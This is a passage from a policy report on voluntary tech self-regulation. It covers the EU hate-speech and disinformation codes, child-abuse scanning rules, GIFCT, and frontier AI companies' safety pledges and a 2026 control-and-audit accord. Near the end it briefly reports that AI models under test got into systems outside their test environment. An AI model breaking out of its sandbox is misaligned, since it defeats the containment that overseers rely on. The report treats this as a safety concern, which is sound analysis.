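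Illegal hate speech here means public incitement to violence or hatred, as national criminal law defines it. Signatories promise to review most notices about such posts within 24 hours, but they don't promise to remove any particular share of the posts. A company that reviews a notice within an hour and wrongly leaves the post up has still met the deadline.

The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) describes the test as "mystery shopping". For up to six weeks, non-profit organisations and public bodies with expertise in hate speech look for posts they believe to be illegal. They report each post through the platform's reporting channel, then record how quickly the company responds and whether it removes the post. Because these groups record the results, a company cannot improve its score by choosing a flattering way to count, as some did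 under the disinformation code.

The organisations that send the notices have also gained influence over the test. Michalon (2025), in *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*, describes how they at first only collected data for the Commission, but over the years began to criticise the test and found ways to back up their criticism.

The next table combines the Commission's factsheets on the first seven rounds with the 2025 results.

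| Round | Notices reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| December 2017 | 82% | 70% |
| December 2018 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| 2025 (new method) | 58% | 61% |

The early improvement was large, but the code may not have caused all of it. In 2017 Germany passed a law allowing fines of up to €50 million for platforms that failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal posts. Companies that hired more reviewers for Germany would have done better in the EU test too.

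The share of notices that companies reviewed within a day then fell by 26 percentage points between the 2020 and 2022 results. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter cannot explain the drop, because the 2022 test took place in the spring, months before the purchase. The companies still reviewed more than half of notices within a day, so the slowdown did not break their main promise.

### The 2025 exercise

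The first test under the revised code ran from early November to mid-December 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct*, 41 organisations from 24 member states sent 3,356 notices. Platforms reviewed 57.7% of them within 24 hours and removed 60.6% of the reported content.

Electron Libre's *Online hate moderation removals hit a plateau* compares that removal rate with about 64% in 2022 and describes a slight decline. The Commission says the method has changed too much for such a comparison. The companies did pass the 50% threshold they had promised to meet. But when the Commission announced the revised code, it also said they would make their best efforts to review two-thirds of the notices in time, and together they fell well short of that.

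A removal rate is harder to judge, because some of the reported posts may have been legal. Only Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube received relevant notices, and all except X considered a significant share of them disputed or mistaken. Many of the mistakes apparently came from organisations using the wrong reporting channel. If the platforms were right about the disputed posts, removing more of them would have raised the removal rate but suppressed lawful speech. X may have agreed with more of the notices, or put less effort into contesting them.

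The International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH), which coordinated the exercise, reports in *ME 2026* that TikTok and Facebook had relatively high removal rates for posts reported by ordinary users, while YouTube and Instagram had much lower ones. Most platforms answered faster and more often than in earlier exercises, but the organisations found the reporting systems complex and opaque.

INACH also criticises platforms for blocking a post in one country or making it less visible instead of deleting it. Blocking by country is defensible under a code based on national law, because a post may be a crime in Germany and legal in the United States. But people elsewhere can still see the post, and outsiders find it harder to check what the platform did.

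### Why X stayed

X does not appear to have publicly explained why it stayed in this code. Inertia is an unlikely reason, since the revised code came out more than two years after Musk's takeover and the signatories asked for it to be recognised.

The main difference from the disinformation code is that the law requires X to deal with illegal hate speech whether or not it signs a code. National criminal law prohibits such speech, and the DSA requires all platforms to handle notices about illegal content. Leaving the hate speech code would have ended the 24-hour promise and the monitoring, but most of the work would have remained, so X would have been freed from far less than it was by leaving the disinformation code.

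The hate-speech code also fits Musk's stated views better. In April 2022 he wrote that by free speech he meant "that which matches the law", and that he opposed censorship that went far beyond the law. X has not always followed this policy, but the policy is consistent with signing a code on illegal posts.

Membership also gave X evidence of compliance to cite under the DSA, which was useful to a company already under investigation over illegal content.

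The audit attached to the code evidently didn't deter X. LinkedIn also accepted the code, though it had declined several disinformation measures as too vague to audit. The target of "at least 50% within 24 hours" is fixed and fairly easy to meet. Companies may therefore object more to audits of vague or demanding promises than to audits in general.

A code on illegal speech still carries some political risk for American companies, because much of what European law prohibits is legal in the United States. *Something Old, Something New*, by Mor and Shany, contrasts the revised code with Meta's decision at about the same time to relax its hate-speech rules in the United States. Meta kept Facebook and Instagram in the European code. It could do both because the code refers to national law.

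### Required reports and voluntary searches

Child-abuse images are illegal almost everywhere, and companies have far less room to argue over what counts than they do with hate speech. US law requires a company that learns of apparent child-abuse material on its service to report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American non-profit, but states that companies need not search for the material. Since 2024, a company with at least 100 million monthly users has faced a fine of up to $850,000 the first time it knowingly and wilfully fails to report.

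A company that searches thoroughly therefore creates more reporting work for itself, while one that doesn't look has little to report. According to NCMEC's figures for 2023, Meta's services sent about 30.6 million reports and Apple sent 267. The differences between their services, and the encryption of much of what people send through Apple, are unlikely to explain the whole gap. In 2021 Apple announced a plan to check photos on users' phones before they were uploaded to its cloud storage. It abandoned the plan the next year after heavy criticism from privacy advocates, which it could do without breaking any reporting law.

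American prosecutors have a reason to want company searches to stay voluntary. The US constitution restricts government searches. If the government ordered companies to search, defendants could argue that the companies were acting as its agents and ask courts to exclude the evidence.

Most searching for known images relies on hash lists. Analysts at NCMEC and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, confirm that an image shows abuse and add its hash to a list. Companies then compare uploads with the list, much as GIFCT's members do with terrorist videos. Specialists outside the platforms verify the entries on the child-abuse lists, a safeguard that GIFCT's database lacks.

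More than 1,900 companies now report to NCMEC, according to Thorn's *A new child safety gap in Europe and why it matters everywhere*, but that figure does not show how many search their services for abuse material. NCMEC counted 61.8 million images, videos and other files in the reports companies sent in 2025. The IWF confirmed child-abuse material in 312,030 reports that year, 7% more than in 2024, according to its *EU Failure on Child Safety*. The rise could reflect more abuse material, better detection or both. One image may also appear in many reports.

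### Sharing signals about people

Companies can use hashes to find copies of an image, but not to detect an adult who approaches a child in a game and then moves the conversation to another app. In November 2023, the Tech Coalition, an industry association, launched Lantern, a programme for such cases. Its first eight participants included Discord, Google, Meta, Roblox and Snap. They share "signals" such as usernames, email addresses and words that offenders use. A signal is only a reason to investigate, and each company decides under its own rules whether to act.

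During the trial phase, the file-hosting service Mega shared web addresses it had removed for breaking its child-safety rules. Meta used them to start a wider investigation and removed more than 10,000 profiles, pages and accounts. Outsiders cannot check how many of those removals were correct. A mistaken signal about a person could also bring an innocent user under suspicion on several services at once, a problem that hashes of images do not raise.

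### X and Thorn

There have been disputes over money in child safety too. Thorn, an American non-profit, develops detection software and supplies it to technology companies, which for a time included X. In June 2025 it told NBC News that it had ended its contract with X for non-payment after months of trying to resolve the matter. X said it was moving to its own technology.

NBC News also found accounts flooding hashtags on X with posts that advertised child-abuse material, which suggests that detection was not working well enough. Replacing a supplier is a normal business decision, and X's system may have been as good as Thorn's. X published no comparison of the two, so outsiders could not tell whether the change made detection better or worse.

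The dispute shows the risk of relying too much on a company's public commitments. X still had to report any child-abuse material it found, and it still said it did not tolerate such material. But it had stopped paying for one of the tools that helped it look, and it had no general duty under US law to buy another.

### When Europe's legal cover first disappeared

The EU's privacy rules for electronic communications generally prevent companies from examining private messages without users' consent. On 21 December 2020, a change in definitions extended these rules to messaging apps and webmail, which left companies unsure whether they could keep scanning messages.

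Facebook switched off some of its detection tools in Europe, as the BBC reported at the time, while Google and Microsoft said they would keep using theirs. NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights* puts the fall in reports concerning the EU at about 58%, and the IWF says the fall took 18 weeks. Facebook was by far the largest source of reports, so its decision probably accounts for much of the drop.

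In July 2021 the EU adopted a temporary exemption that allowed companies to scan voluntarily for child-abuse images, and in 2024 it extended the exemption to 3 April 2026. The exemption was meant to last until the EU agreed on a permanent law, which the Commission had proposed in May 2022. When talks on that law dragged on, the Commission asked for two more years.

On 11 March 2026 the European Parliament voted 458 to 103 for a shorter extension that would have excluded encrypted messages, according to its *Child sexual abuse online*. Parliament could not reach agreement with the national governments. On 26 March it voted 311 to 228 against the Commission's proposal, and the exemption expired eight days later.

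### What companies did in 2026

Before the vote, technology companies called a lapse "irresponsible" in Google's *EU lawmakers must act now to ensure the continued protection of children* (2026). After the lapse, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced in Google's *Reaffirming commitment to child safety* that they would "continue to take voluntary action" on their messaging services. Meta's choice mattered most because of what had happened in 2020.

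The four companies took some legal risk by continuing to scan. Tar (2026) reported in *Platforms face EU legal ‘gray zone’ to continue scanning* that lawyers saw an increased risk of court challenges. Child-protection groups disagreed about the law. NCMEC wrote that platforms were "no longer able" to detect the material voluntarily, while the IWF says that the law did not explicitly prohibit detection without the exemption but left companies uncertain.

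German police had expected tips to fall drastically. Figures that Meister (2026) obtained from the government and the federal police (BKA) showed only a slight decrease, as reported in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch*. In June the BKA was still receiving more than 500 tips a day from NCMEC. It had received 205,728 in 2024, or about 560 a day, according to BMI, BKA and UBSKM's *Bundeslagebild Sexualdelikte gegen Kinder und Jugendliche 2024* (2025). The BKA said that the numbers often fluctuate and that it had so far found no specific link with the end of the exemption.

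The German figures count strongly against the prediction of an immediate collapse, but Meister goes too far in concluding that the exemption was unnecessary. The exemption concerned only messages, while NCMEC's tips also cover material on other kinds of service, so the total could hide a fall in message scanning. The companies also had reason to expect that lawmakers would soon restore the exemption, and might not have accepted the legal risk for years. Smaller companies with fewer lawyers may have stopped scanning without announcing it.

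The contrast with 2020 shows how much the result depended on a few companies. Legal cover disappeared both times, but in 2026 Meta promised to carry on. One likely reason is that companies now had other legal arguments. According to Meister, they relied on their own terms of service and on the DSA, which did not exist in 2020. They had also seen how much public criticism a sudden fall in reports could bring.

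The four companies' promise also had a weakness, because "voluntary action" could mean checking every unencrypted message or much less, and the companies did not publish figures showing which tools they had kept on. TikTok had joined the March appeal but was not among the four in April, though its absence alone does not show that it stopped scanning.

### How the exemption returned

After the exemption lapsed, the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, proposed that the national governments send the text back for another vote, and they did. *The “Chat Control 1.0” saga* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, explains why the outcome differed in July. At this stage, opponents needed 360 votes, a majority of all members, to reject the text. They won 314 to 276 but fell short of 360, and more than 100 members were absent.

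EDRi considers this an abuse of the procedure. The rules allowed it, but an exemption that more members voted against than for has a weak political basis. Opponents did secure an amendment excluding end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read.

The new exemption took effect on 31 July 2026. *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) requires companies that rely on the exemption to use the least intrusive technology available and tell users that they scan. A person must confirm any newly discovered image before the company reports it. Companies must also publish yearly figures on the data they process, the abuse they find and the errors their tools make, with the first due by the end of January 2027. These figures should supply some of the evidence missing during the lapse, although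 they will cover scanning under the new rules.

### The privacy objections

Opponents object most strongly to the scale of the scanning, which covers the messages of people whom nobody suspects of a crime. The IWF replies that detection is "not mass surveillance", because software looks only for specific signs of abuse and people see only what it flags. These safeguards limit the intrusion, but the tools still have to examine everybody's messages to find the few that match. Lawmakers acknowledged in the exemption's preamble that scanning interferes with the privacy of all users, but argued that this can be justified under strict conditions.

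Errors are a second concern. Only about 52% of the tips that German police received from NCMEC in 2024 (106,353) were relevant under German criminal law. Donata Vogtschmidt, a left-wing member of the German parliament, calls the rest false reports that intrude on the privacy of minors in particular. Some may not be technical errors, because a picture can be reportable in the United States but legal in Germany. The person in the picture loses privacy either way. Software that matches known images should make fewer mistakes than software that looks for new images or for grooming, in which an adult approaches a child with the aim of sexual abuse.

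Critics also fear that governments could use the same tools for other purposes. This is technically possible because a matching system detects whatever is on its list, and GIFCT's database once contained a harmless music video. The IWF's reply that the tools "cannot be used" to monitor political content is therefore too strong. A better reply is that the law restricts scanning to child abuse and independent organisations check the lists, though this protection depends on the law and those organisations remaining in place.

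Encryption sharpens the disagreement. The IWF favours "upload prevention", in which the user's device checks an image before encrypting it, and argues that this leaves the encryption intact. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), by the anoni.net community, recounts that a group of security researchers argued in 2021 that such checks amount to bulk interception spread across every device. Both descriptions can be accurate, because the message stays encrypted on its way to the recipient but the sender can no longer assume that nothing has inspected it.

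These objections have shaped the talks on a permanent law. By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally agreed to leave encrypted messages out of the law. At least nine governments wanted companies to be free to search for known images, new images and grooming. Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images, aim them at particular users and require approval in advance. The Commission's representative said legal uncertainty still kept some companies from searching on a large scale across the EU. The next round of talks was scheduled for 8 December. If the talks fail, the temporary exemption will run until 3 April 2028.

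## Comparing the explanations for leaving, cutting back and staying

X has left some voluntary arrangements and stayed in others, while Google gave up all its fact-checking measures but kept filing reports. No single motive, such as saving money or avoiding political trouble, explains all these decisions. Looking at what a company gains and loses by keeping a promise helps explain them.

### Keeping a promise as a calculation

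A company has a reason to keep a promise while

B + (p × F) > C + R

B is the company's benefit from doing the work, such as fewer complaints or access to a shared tool. F is what it would lose if somebody showed it had broken the promise, and p is the probability of that, so p × F is the expected penalty. C is the cost of doing the work. R is the risk of belonging, which includes the lawsuits, subpoenas, audit fees and political attacks a company faces because it takes part.

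If the left side is smaller, the company can either leave the promise unkept or formally drop it. Dropping it also has drawbacks (D), mostly criticism and the trouble of explaining the decision.

Suppose Platform A has promised to work with fact-checkers in every EU country. All figures are invented and in millions of euros a year. The work would cost 5.0 and bring benefits of 2.0, and dropping the promise would cost 0.5. At first nobody audits the platform. If it neglects the promise, there is a 10% chance that someone exposes this, which would cost it 1.0, so the expected penalty is 0.1. The risk of belonging to the code is also 0.1.

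Then the law requires a yearly audit. The chance of exposure rises to 80%, and the penalty for exposure rises to 2.0 because the platform has to answer the auditor and a regulator may read the report. The expected penalty is now 1.6, and the auditor's fee raises the risk of membership to 0.2.

| Platform A's choice | Without an audit | With a yearly audit |
|---|---|---|
| Do the work (B − C − R) | 2.0 − 5.0 − 0.1 = −3.1 | 2.0 − 5.0 − 0.2 = −3.2 |
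| Leave the promise unkept (−pF − R) | −0.1 − 0.1 = −0.2 | −1.6 − 0.2 = −1.8 |
| Drop the promise (−D) | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Platform A doesn't do the work with or without the audit, because the left side of the inequality stays below the right (2.1 against 5.1 without the audit, 3.6 against 5.2 with it). But the audit makes dropping the promise cheaper than leaving it unfulfilled, so the platform drops it. Outsiders who see this cutback may think the platform's conduct has got worse, although it is doing as much fact-checking as before.

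The same audit can also improve a company's conduct. Platform B is identical except that the work would cost it only 2.2. Without an audit, it loses 0.3 overall by doing the work, slightly more than the 0.2 it loses by neglecting the promise. With the audit, it loses 0.4 by doing the work, which is now less than it would lose by any other choice, so it starts working with fact-checkers.

A heavier penalty would not lead Platform A to do the same. If exposure cost ten times as much, the inequality would hold easily, at 18.0 against 5.2, but the platform could still avoid the penalty by dropping the promise for 0.5. Platform A would do the promised work only if dropping the promise cost more than 3.2. The inequality is therefore a good guide only when withdrawing is costly, but under the EU disinformation code a company could withdraw from a measure by giving its reasons in writing.

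YouTube's history resembles Platform A's, since the EFCSN says the service had neglected its fact-checking promises before dropping them. Bing, by contrast, dropped its fact-checking promises but kept using fact-checks. It probably benefited from the work more than the work cost, and by withdrawing the promises it could keep the benefit and avoid the audit. A company in that position needs another reason to make a promise.

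### Clubs, audits and reputation

Researchers who study pollution have examined why firms accept the costs of voluntary environmental programmes, which have far more members than the platform codes and better data. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) treats such a programme as a club whose members meet a costly standard and in return share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. A factory can reduce its pollution without joining, but membership makes the effort visible to neighbours and regulators, who couldn't easily see it otherwise.

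Potoski and Prakash's example is ISO 14001, an international standard for how a site manages its effect on the environment. Setting up the required system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site. They compared 3,709 American facilities subject to clean-air rules, of which 151 were certified by the end of 2001. They measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent in breach of the rules, taking account of its record in 1995 and 1996 and using a statistical model to adjust for the kinds of facility that seek certification. They estimated that certification reduced the time in breach by about seven percentage points, or 25 days a year.

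The unadjusted difference was much smaller, at about four days a year. Certified facilities were in breach 11.4% of the time and the others 12.5%. Some adjustment is reasonable, because facilities with middling records were the most likely to join, but most of the estimated benefit depends on the adjustment. Potoski and Prakash also had no data on other voluntary programmes that might explain some of the benefit. In a later book, they reported that certified sites also pollute less on average.

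The researchers think outside audits are an important reason for the result. Managers and regulators repeatedly told them that audits discouraged members from shirking, but they did not test this directly. They also recognise that audits are a risk to members, because an audit may uncover violations that a regulator then punishes. About half of American states protect companies that find and correct their own violations. Facilities in those states were not significantly more likely to join, so there is no clear sign that fear of what an audit might reveal kept companies out. LinkedIn's complaints about auditors are stronger evidence of such a fear, but they come from one company.

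The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme had no outside audits in its early years. The industry's main trade association started it in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled anyone for falling short.

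King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested two opposing predictions about Responsible Care. One was that members would improve faster than other companies, because they could shame laggards and share good methods. The other was that poor performers would join for the reputation and then do little. They used official records of toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996 from 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and sector.

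Members polluted more than other companies in their sectors and improved no faster. In some models they improved more slowly, but this difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The models explained little of the variation in improvement. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make them look dirtier than they were. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying the programme had done harm, but more confident that it had not helped members overtake non-members.

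Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so anyone who looked only at members could have credited Responsible Care with a large success. The platforms' reports have the same problem, since they describe what signatories did but not what they would have done without a code.

King and Lenox suggest that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who can investigate a company and have no stake in protecting it. They point to the American nuclear industry, whose safety institute twice gave its findings about a member to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. The chemical industry later moved in this direction. By 2002 it had replaced its codes with a new management system and required outside verification of a security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution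 problems* (2002). The Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* says that the more successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of law to discipline members, and often have third parties check them.

Until 2025 the EU disinformation code was much like Responsible Care, since companies chose their own measures, reported on themselves and could not be expelled. Recognition under the DSA added outside audits like those of ISO 14001. But a factory has to adopt the whole ISO system to be certified, whereas a platform can decline a measure and still call itself a signatory. This made it easy for companies like Platform A to get out of commitments.

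GIFCT is closer to ISO 14001 in this respect, because a company has to meet all its entry criteria. GIFCT reports that during 2025, three platforms working with its membership programme published their first transparency report and six made a public commitment to human rights. These modest steps suggest that a company will accept extra duties when it wants to join a body, but they do not show that the platforms removed more terrorist content.

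One member can also damage a group's shared reputation. *Khaleej Times*, citing *The Sunday Times*, reported that while X was on GIFCT's board, other members thought its presence undermined the group's credibility.

### Self-regulation under threat of law

Governments can add to the expected penalty by threatening to legislate, which political scientists call the "shadow of hierarchy". *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) compared voluntary environmental agreements in two European industries and found that the threat of a law made companies willing to regulate themselves. Once the agreements had averted the law, the threat became weak, and differences in performance between the two industries depended on what the market rewarded.

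The early history of the EU disinformation code fits the first half of this finding well. The Commission threatened to legislate, companies signed, and their performance was uneven. The later history is different because the code did not prevent legislation, and the companies cut their commitments just as the code was about to become part of the DSA. The threat of legislation can evidently get companies to sign a code without making them willing to accept legal scrutiny of everything they signed.

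Threats do not always have even the first effect. Niclas Meyer studied self-regulation in intermodal transport, in which containers move between ships, trains and lorries. Companies found the Commission's threat of a law very credible, and EU institutions had considerable control over the process. Yet the threat failed to strengthen self-regulation and was even counterproductive.

Rewards from a regulator can also disappoint. Coglianese and Nash found in *Government Clubs* that the government-run environmental programmes offering the greatest regulatory benefits tended to have the fewest members, which they attribute to how agencies design the programmes. Presumably an agency that offers a company relief from regulation also demands more from it. Once the EU code was recognised, signatories could likewise cite it as evidence of compliance but had to undergo an audit. The large platforms took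 this benefit while reducing the demands on them by accepting fewer measures.

### Six explanations against the cases

The next table lists six explanations, with the cases that fit each one best and worst. The second column shows which part of the calculation each explanation mainly concerns.

| Explanation | Part | Best fit | Worst fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct cost | C | Fact-checking measures in the EU code fall 64% in 2025 | GIFCT makes dues compulsory; seven platforms join and one leaves |
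| Change of owner | All | Twitter leaves the EU disinformation code | Google and Microsoft cut measures without a new owner |
| Approaching legal force | p × F, R | LinkedIn cites the audit when it drops measures | All 12 services sign the hate-speech code as it gains legal status |
| Political pressure | R | The advertisers' alliance GARM closes | Four platforms still report under the EU code after a year of subpoenas |
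| Rivals' conduct | B, D | TikTok makes its fact-checking promise conditional | The other large platforms stay after Twitter leaves |
| Usefulness of the shared tool | B | Almost all GIFCT members stay when dues begin | X leaves GIFCT |

Direct cost is a less convincing explanation than it first appears. Fact-checking requires staff and payments in many countries, so a company trying to save money might well cut it first. But Bing dropped its commitment to fact-checking and kept doing at least some of the work. Democracy Reporting International noted that YouTube and Google Search also dropped a measure requiring them to publish the main factors behind their recommendations. Publishing these would have cost little. GIFCT's dues are harder to interpret because they depend on a member's tier, and they may have been too small to drive anyone away.

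The change of owner explains much of what Twitter, later X, did, but almost nothing about the other companies. Twitter's exit in 2023 and X's departure from GIFCT are the only complete exits by a large platform among these cases, and both happened under Elon Musk. Yet X stayed in the hate-speech code and the Christchurch Call under him. His arrival made an exit more likely, but the demands of each arrangement also seem to have mattered.

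The best explanation for the 2025 cuts is that the disinformation code was about to gain legal force. The main evidence is that LinkedIn gave the audit as a reason in writing. However, Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* described the disinformation code as following the hate-speech code into the DSA. Companies accepted legal status for the hate-speech code and cut back their commitments under the disinformation code within days, so the prospect of an audit cannot have been enough by itself to cause the cuts.

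If the prospect of an audit led Meta to drop measures, it should have dropped fewer for WhatsApp and Messenger, which Democracy Reporting International says fall outside the DSA in principle. Meta dropped three measures for each, or 9%, compared with 14% for Facebook and 15% for Instagram. This fits the explanation, but the difference is too small to prove much.

Political pressure explains the closure of GARM better than it explains any decision about the European codes. If it was a strong general influence, it should also have discouraged companies from joining similar bodies in 2025. The House Judiciary Committee's criticism extended beyond disinformation. It also attacked the EU Internet Forum, which the Commission founded in 2015, over a handbook for platforms that listed "populist rhetoric" and "political satire". GIFCT nevertheless gained six members overall that year. Companies may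 consider GIFCT's subject, terrorism, politically safer, or may have thought the committee was unlikely to pursue an American organisation run largely by companies.

The explanation that platforms followed their rivals rests mostly on TikTok's own statement, yet TikTok kept its promise after Google had abandoned the same one. Meta also signed up to most of the fact-checking measures five days after Google had withdrawn from them. The order of signatures is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the companies met regularly in the code's Task-force and may have known one another's plans. All the platforms dropped the promise to fund a body for vetting researchers, but they may have done so because the Commission was preparing rules on the same subject, not because they copied each other.

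A useful tool gives members a reason to stay that promises alone do not. GIFCT apparently had 33 members before 2025, and 32 of them stayed when it introduced compulsory dues. The tool is probably worth most to small companies. 4D Hype, a new platform that joined that year, wanted to "strengthen our systems" and draw on the wider industry's capacity, while X could rely more on its own systems. Still, a tool does not keep every member, and a code can keep most of its members without one. No company is known to have renounced the Christchurch Call, which offers much less practical help.

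Companies may not join GIFCT mainly for the database. None of the seven platforms that joined in 2025 appeared on GIFCT's list of database users at the end of the year. GIFCT also tells prospective members that joining will improve their credibility with policymakers, users and civil society, the kind of benefit Potoski and Prakash describe. However, outsiders could not easily tell a company that wanted only the reputation from one that was still connecting its systems.

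### Explanations the cases cannot separate

Twitter changed owners and cut staff around the same time, a few months before it left the EU code. No other platform went through only one of these changes, so comparing Twitter with the companies that stayed cannot separate the effect of cost from that of the owner's opinions.

The cuts of January 2025 came as the audit approached and the government changed in the United States. There is better evidence that the law prompted the cuts than that politics did, but a company could have had both reasons and published only one. A manager worried about accusations of censorship could truthfully cite audit problems without mentioning that worry.

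Even the withdrawal of a single measure may fit two explanations equally well. Microsoft Advertising dropped a general commitment to provide adequate money and staff for its work under the code. It may have wanted to spend less, or to avoid having an auditor decide what was adequate.

X's departure from GIFCT is just as hard to explain. GIFCT had just introduced compulsory dues, and other members were reportedly unhappy with X's presence. Outsiders cannot tell whether X lost interest or other members made it feel unwelcome. GARM's closure is similarly hard to explain because it came within weeks of both a critical congressional report and X's lawsuit.

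Companies may have stayed in the hate-speech code because the law already required the work or because the target was easy to meet. The disinformation code differs in both respects, so comparing the two codes cannot separate these explanations, even though both gained legal status in 2025 and had many of the same signatories. Separating them would require a code on illegal content with demanding targets, or one on legal content with easy targets.

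There are also very few independent decisions to compare. Democracy Reporting International counted measures for 11 services, but these belong to only four companies, and services with the same owner tended to make similar cuts. Microsoft's three services, for example, each gave up more than half of its measures. The data are therefore closer to four observations than to 11, and six explanations can be combined to fit almost any pattern in so few. King and Lenox could compare about 1,500 companies, most of them non-members, and had emissions records from before the programme began. For disinformation, nobody has equivalent records, and there is no large group of similar platforms that never signed.

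TikTok's condition may eventually allow a clearer test of whether a platform cuts back because a rival did. If Meta gave up its European fact-checking measures and TikTok followed within weeks, while TikTok's audit duties and costs stayed the same, Meta's decision would be the most likely reason. If TikTok kept its measures, the condition would look more like an unneeded precaution.

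## What frontier AI companies pledged and what became of it

A small group of companies develops the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Since July 2023 these companies have made safety promises to governments in America, Asia and Europe, and several have written their own safety policies. A few also joined the Christchurch Call and GIFCT, but those concern terrorist content.

| Pledge | Date | Companies | Means of checking |
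|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | None |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 at first, more later | Companies publish their own safety frameworks |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | July 2025 | 21 for the whole code, xAI for one chapter | The European Commission, under the EU's AI Act |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 6 | Auditors whom the companies hire |

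### The White House commitments of 2023

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration in July 2023. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, followed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to test their models by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model. The other four commitments covered marking AI-generated sound and images, reporting publicly on what models can and cannot do, studying risks to society, and working on problems such as cancer and climate change.

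The July pledges applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so they did not cover the products the companies were already selling. The White House did not set up a way to monitor compliance.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the text. The commitment on risks to society, for example, became four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 75.6% of them. The whole team settled the rest.

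The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13%, but had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and none met all three indicators. The paper gives the average for this item as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure.

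These scores measure disclosure as much as conduct. The companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. A company could therefore have protected its weights and still scored zero because the public had no evidence of it. Some of the zeros also went to companies that hardly develop models of their own.

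The scoring was generous in other places. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those with no sound or image models passed automatically. Meta's partnerships with Thorn and NCMEC earned it the point for protecting children, although end-to-end encryption on its services prevents abuse images from being detected.

The study also cannot show that the pledge changed what companies did. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September 2023 scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months between signing and the study's cut-off, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fit the commitments. Companies also scored best where they had a commercial reason to act. All 16 described what their models could do, which helps to sell them, but none met the indicator on helping citizens understand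 AI.

### A second White House pledge

Those scores stop at the end of 2024. On 23 January 2025 President Trump told officials to end the previous administration's measures to regulate advanced AI, as the Arms Control Association reports in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. Nobody cancelled the voluntary commitments, but the administration that had said it would keep reminding the companies of them had left office.

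The Trump administration obtained its own pledge on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had signed in 2023, were not among them. The accord calls for four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release.
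2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them.

Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into other systems. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had recently disclosed that models under test had got into systems outside the test environment.

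The accord creates no legal duty, but Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

Officials from a White House task force met the signatories in early December, The Jerusalem Post reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The 2023 commitments had nothing comparable. But each company chooses and pays its auditors, who report to its board. Unless the companies publish the results, outsiders will know that an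 audit took place but not what it found.

### Bletchley and Seoul

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four leading developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute the promised access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The arrangement was less than six months old, so some of the delay may have come from negotiating terms, but the companies still did not keep the agreement for any model they released in the meantime.

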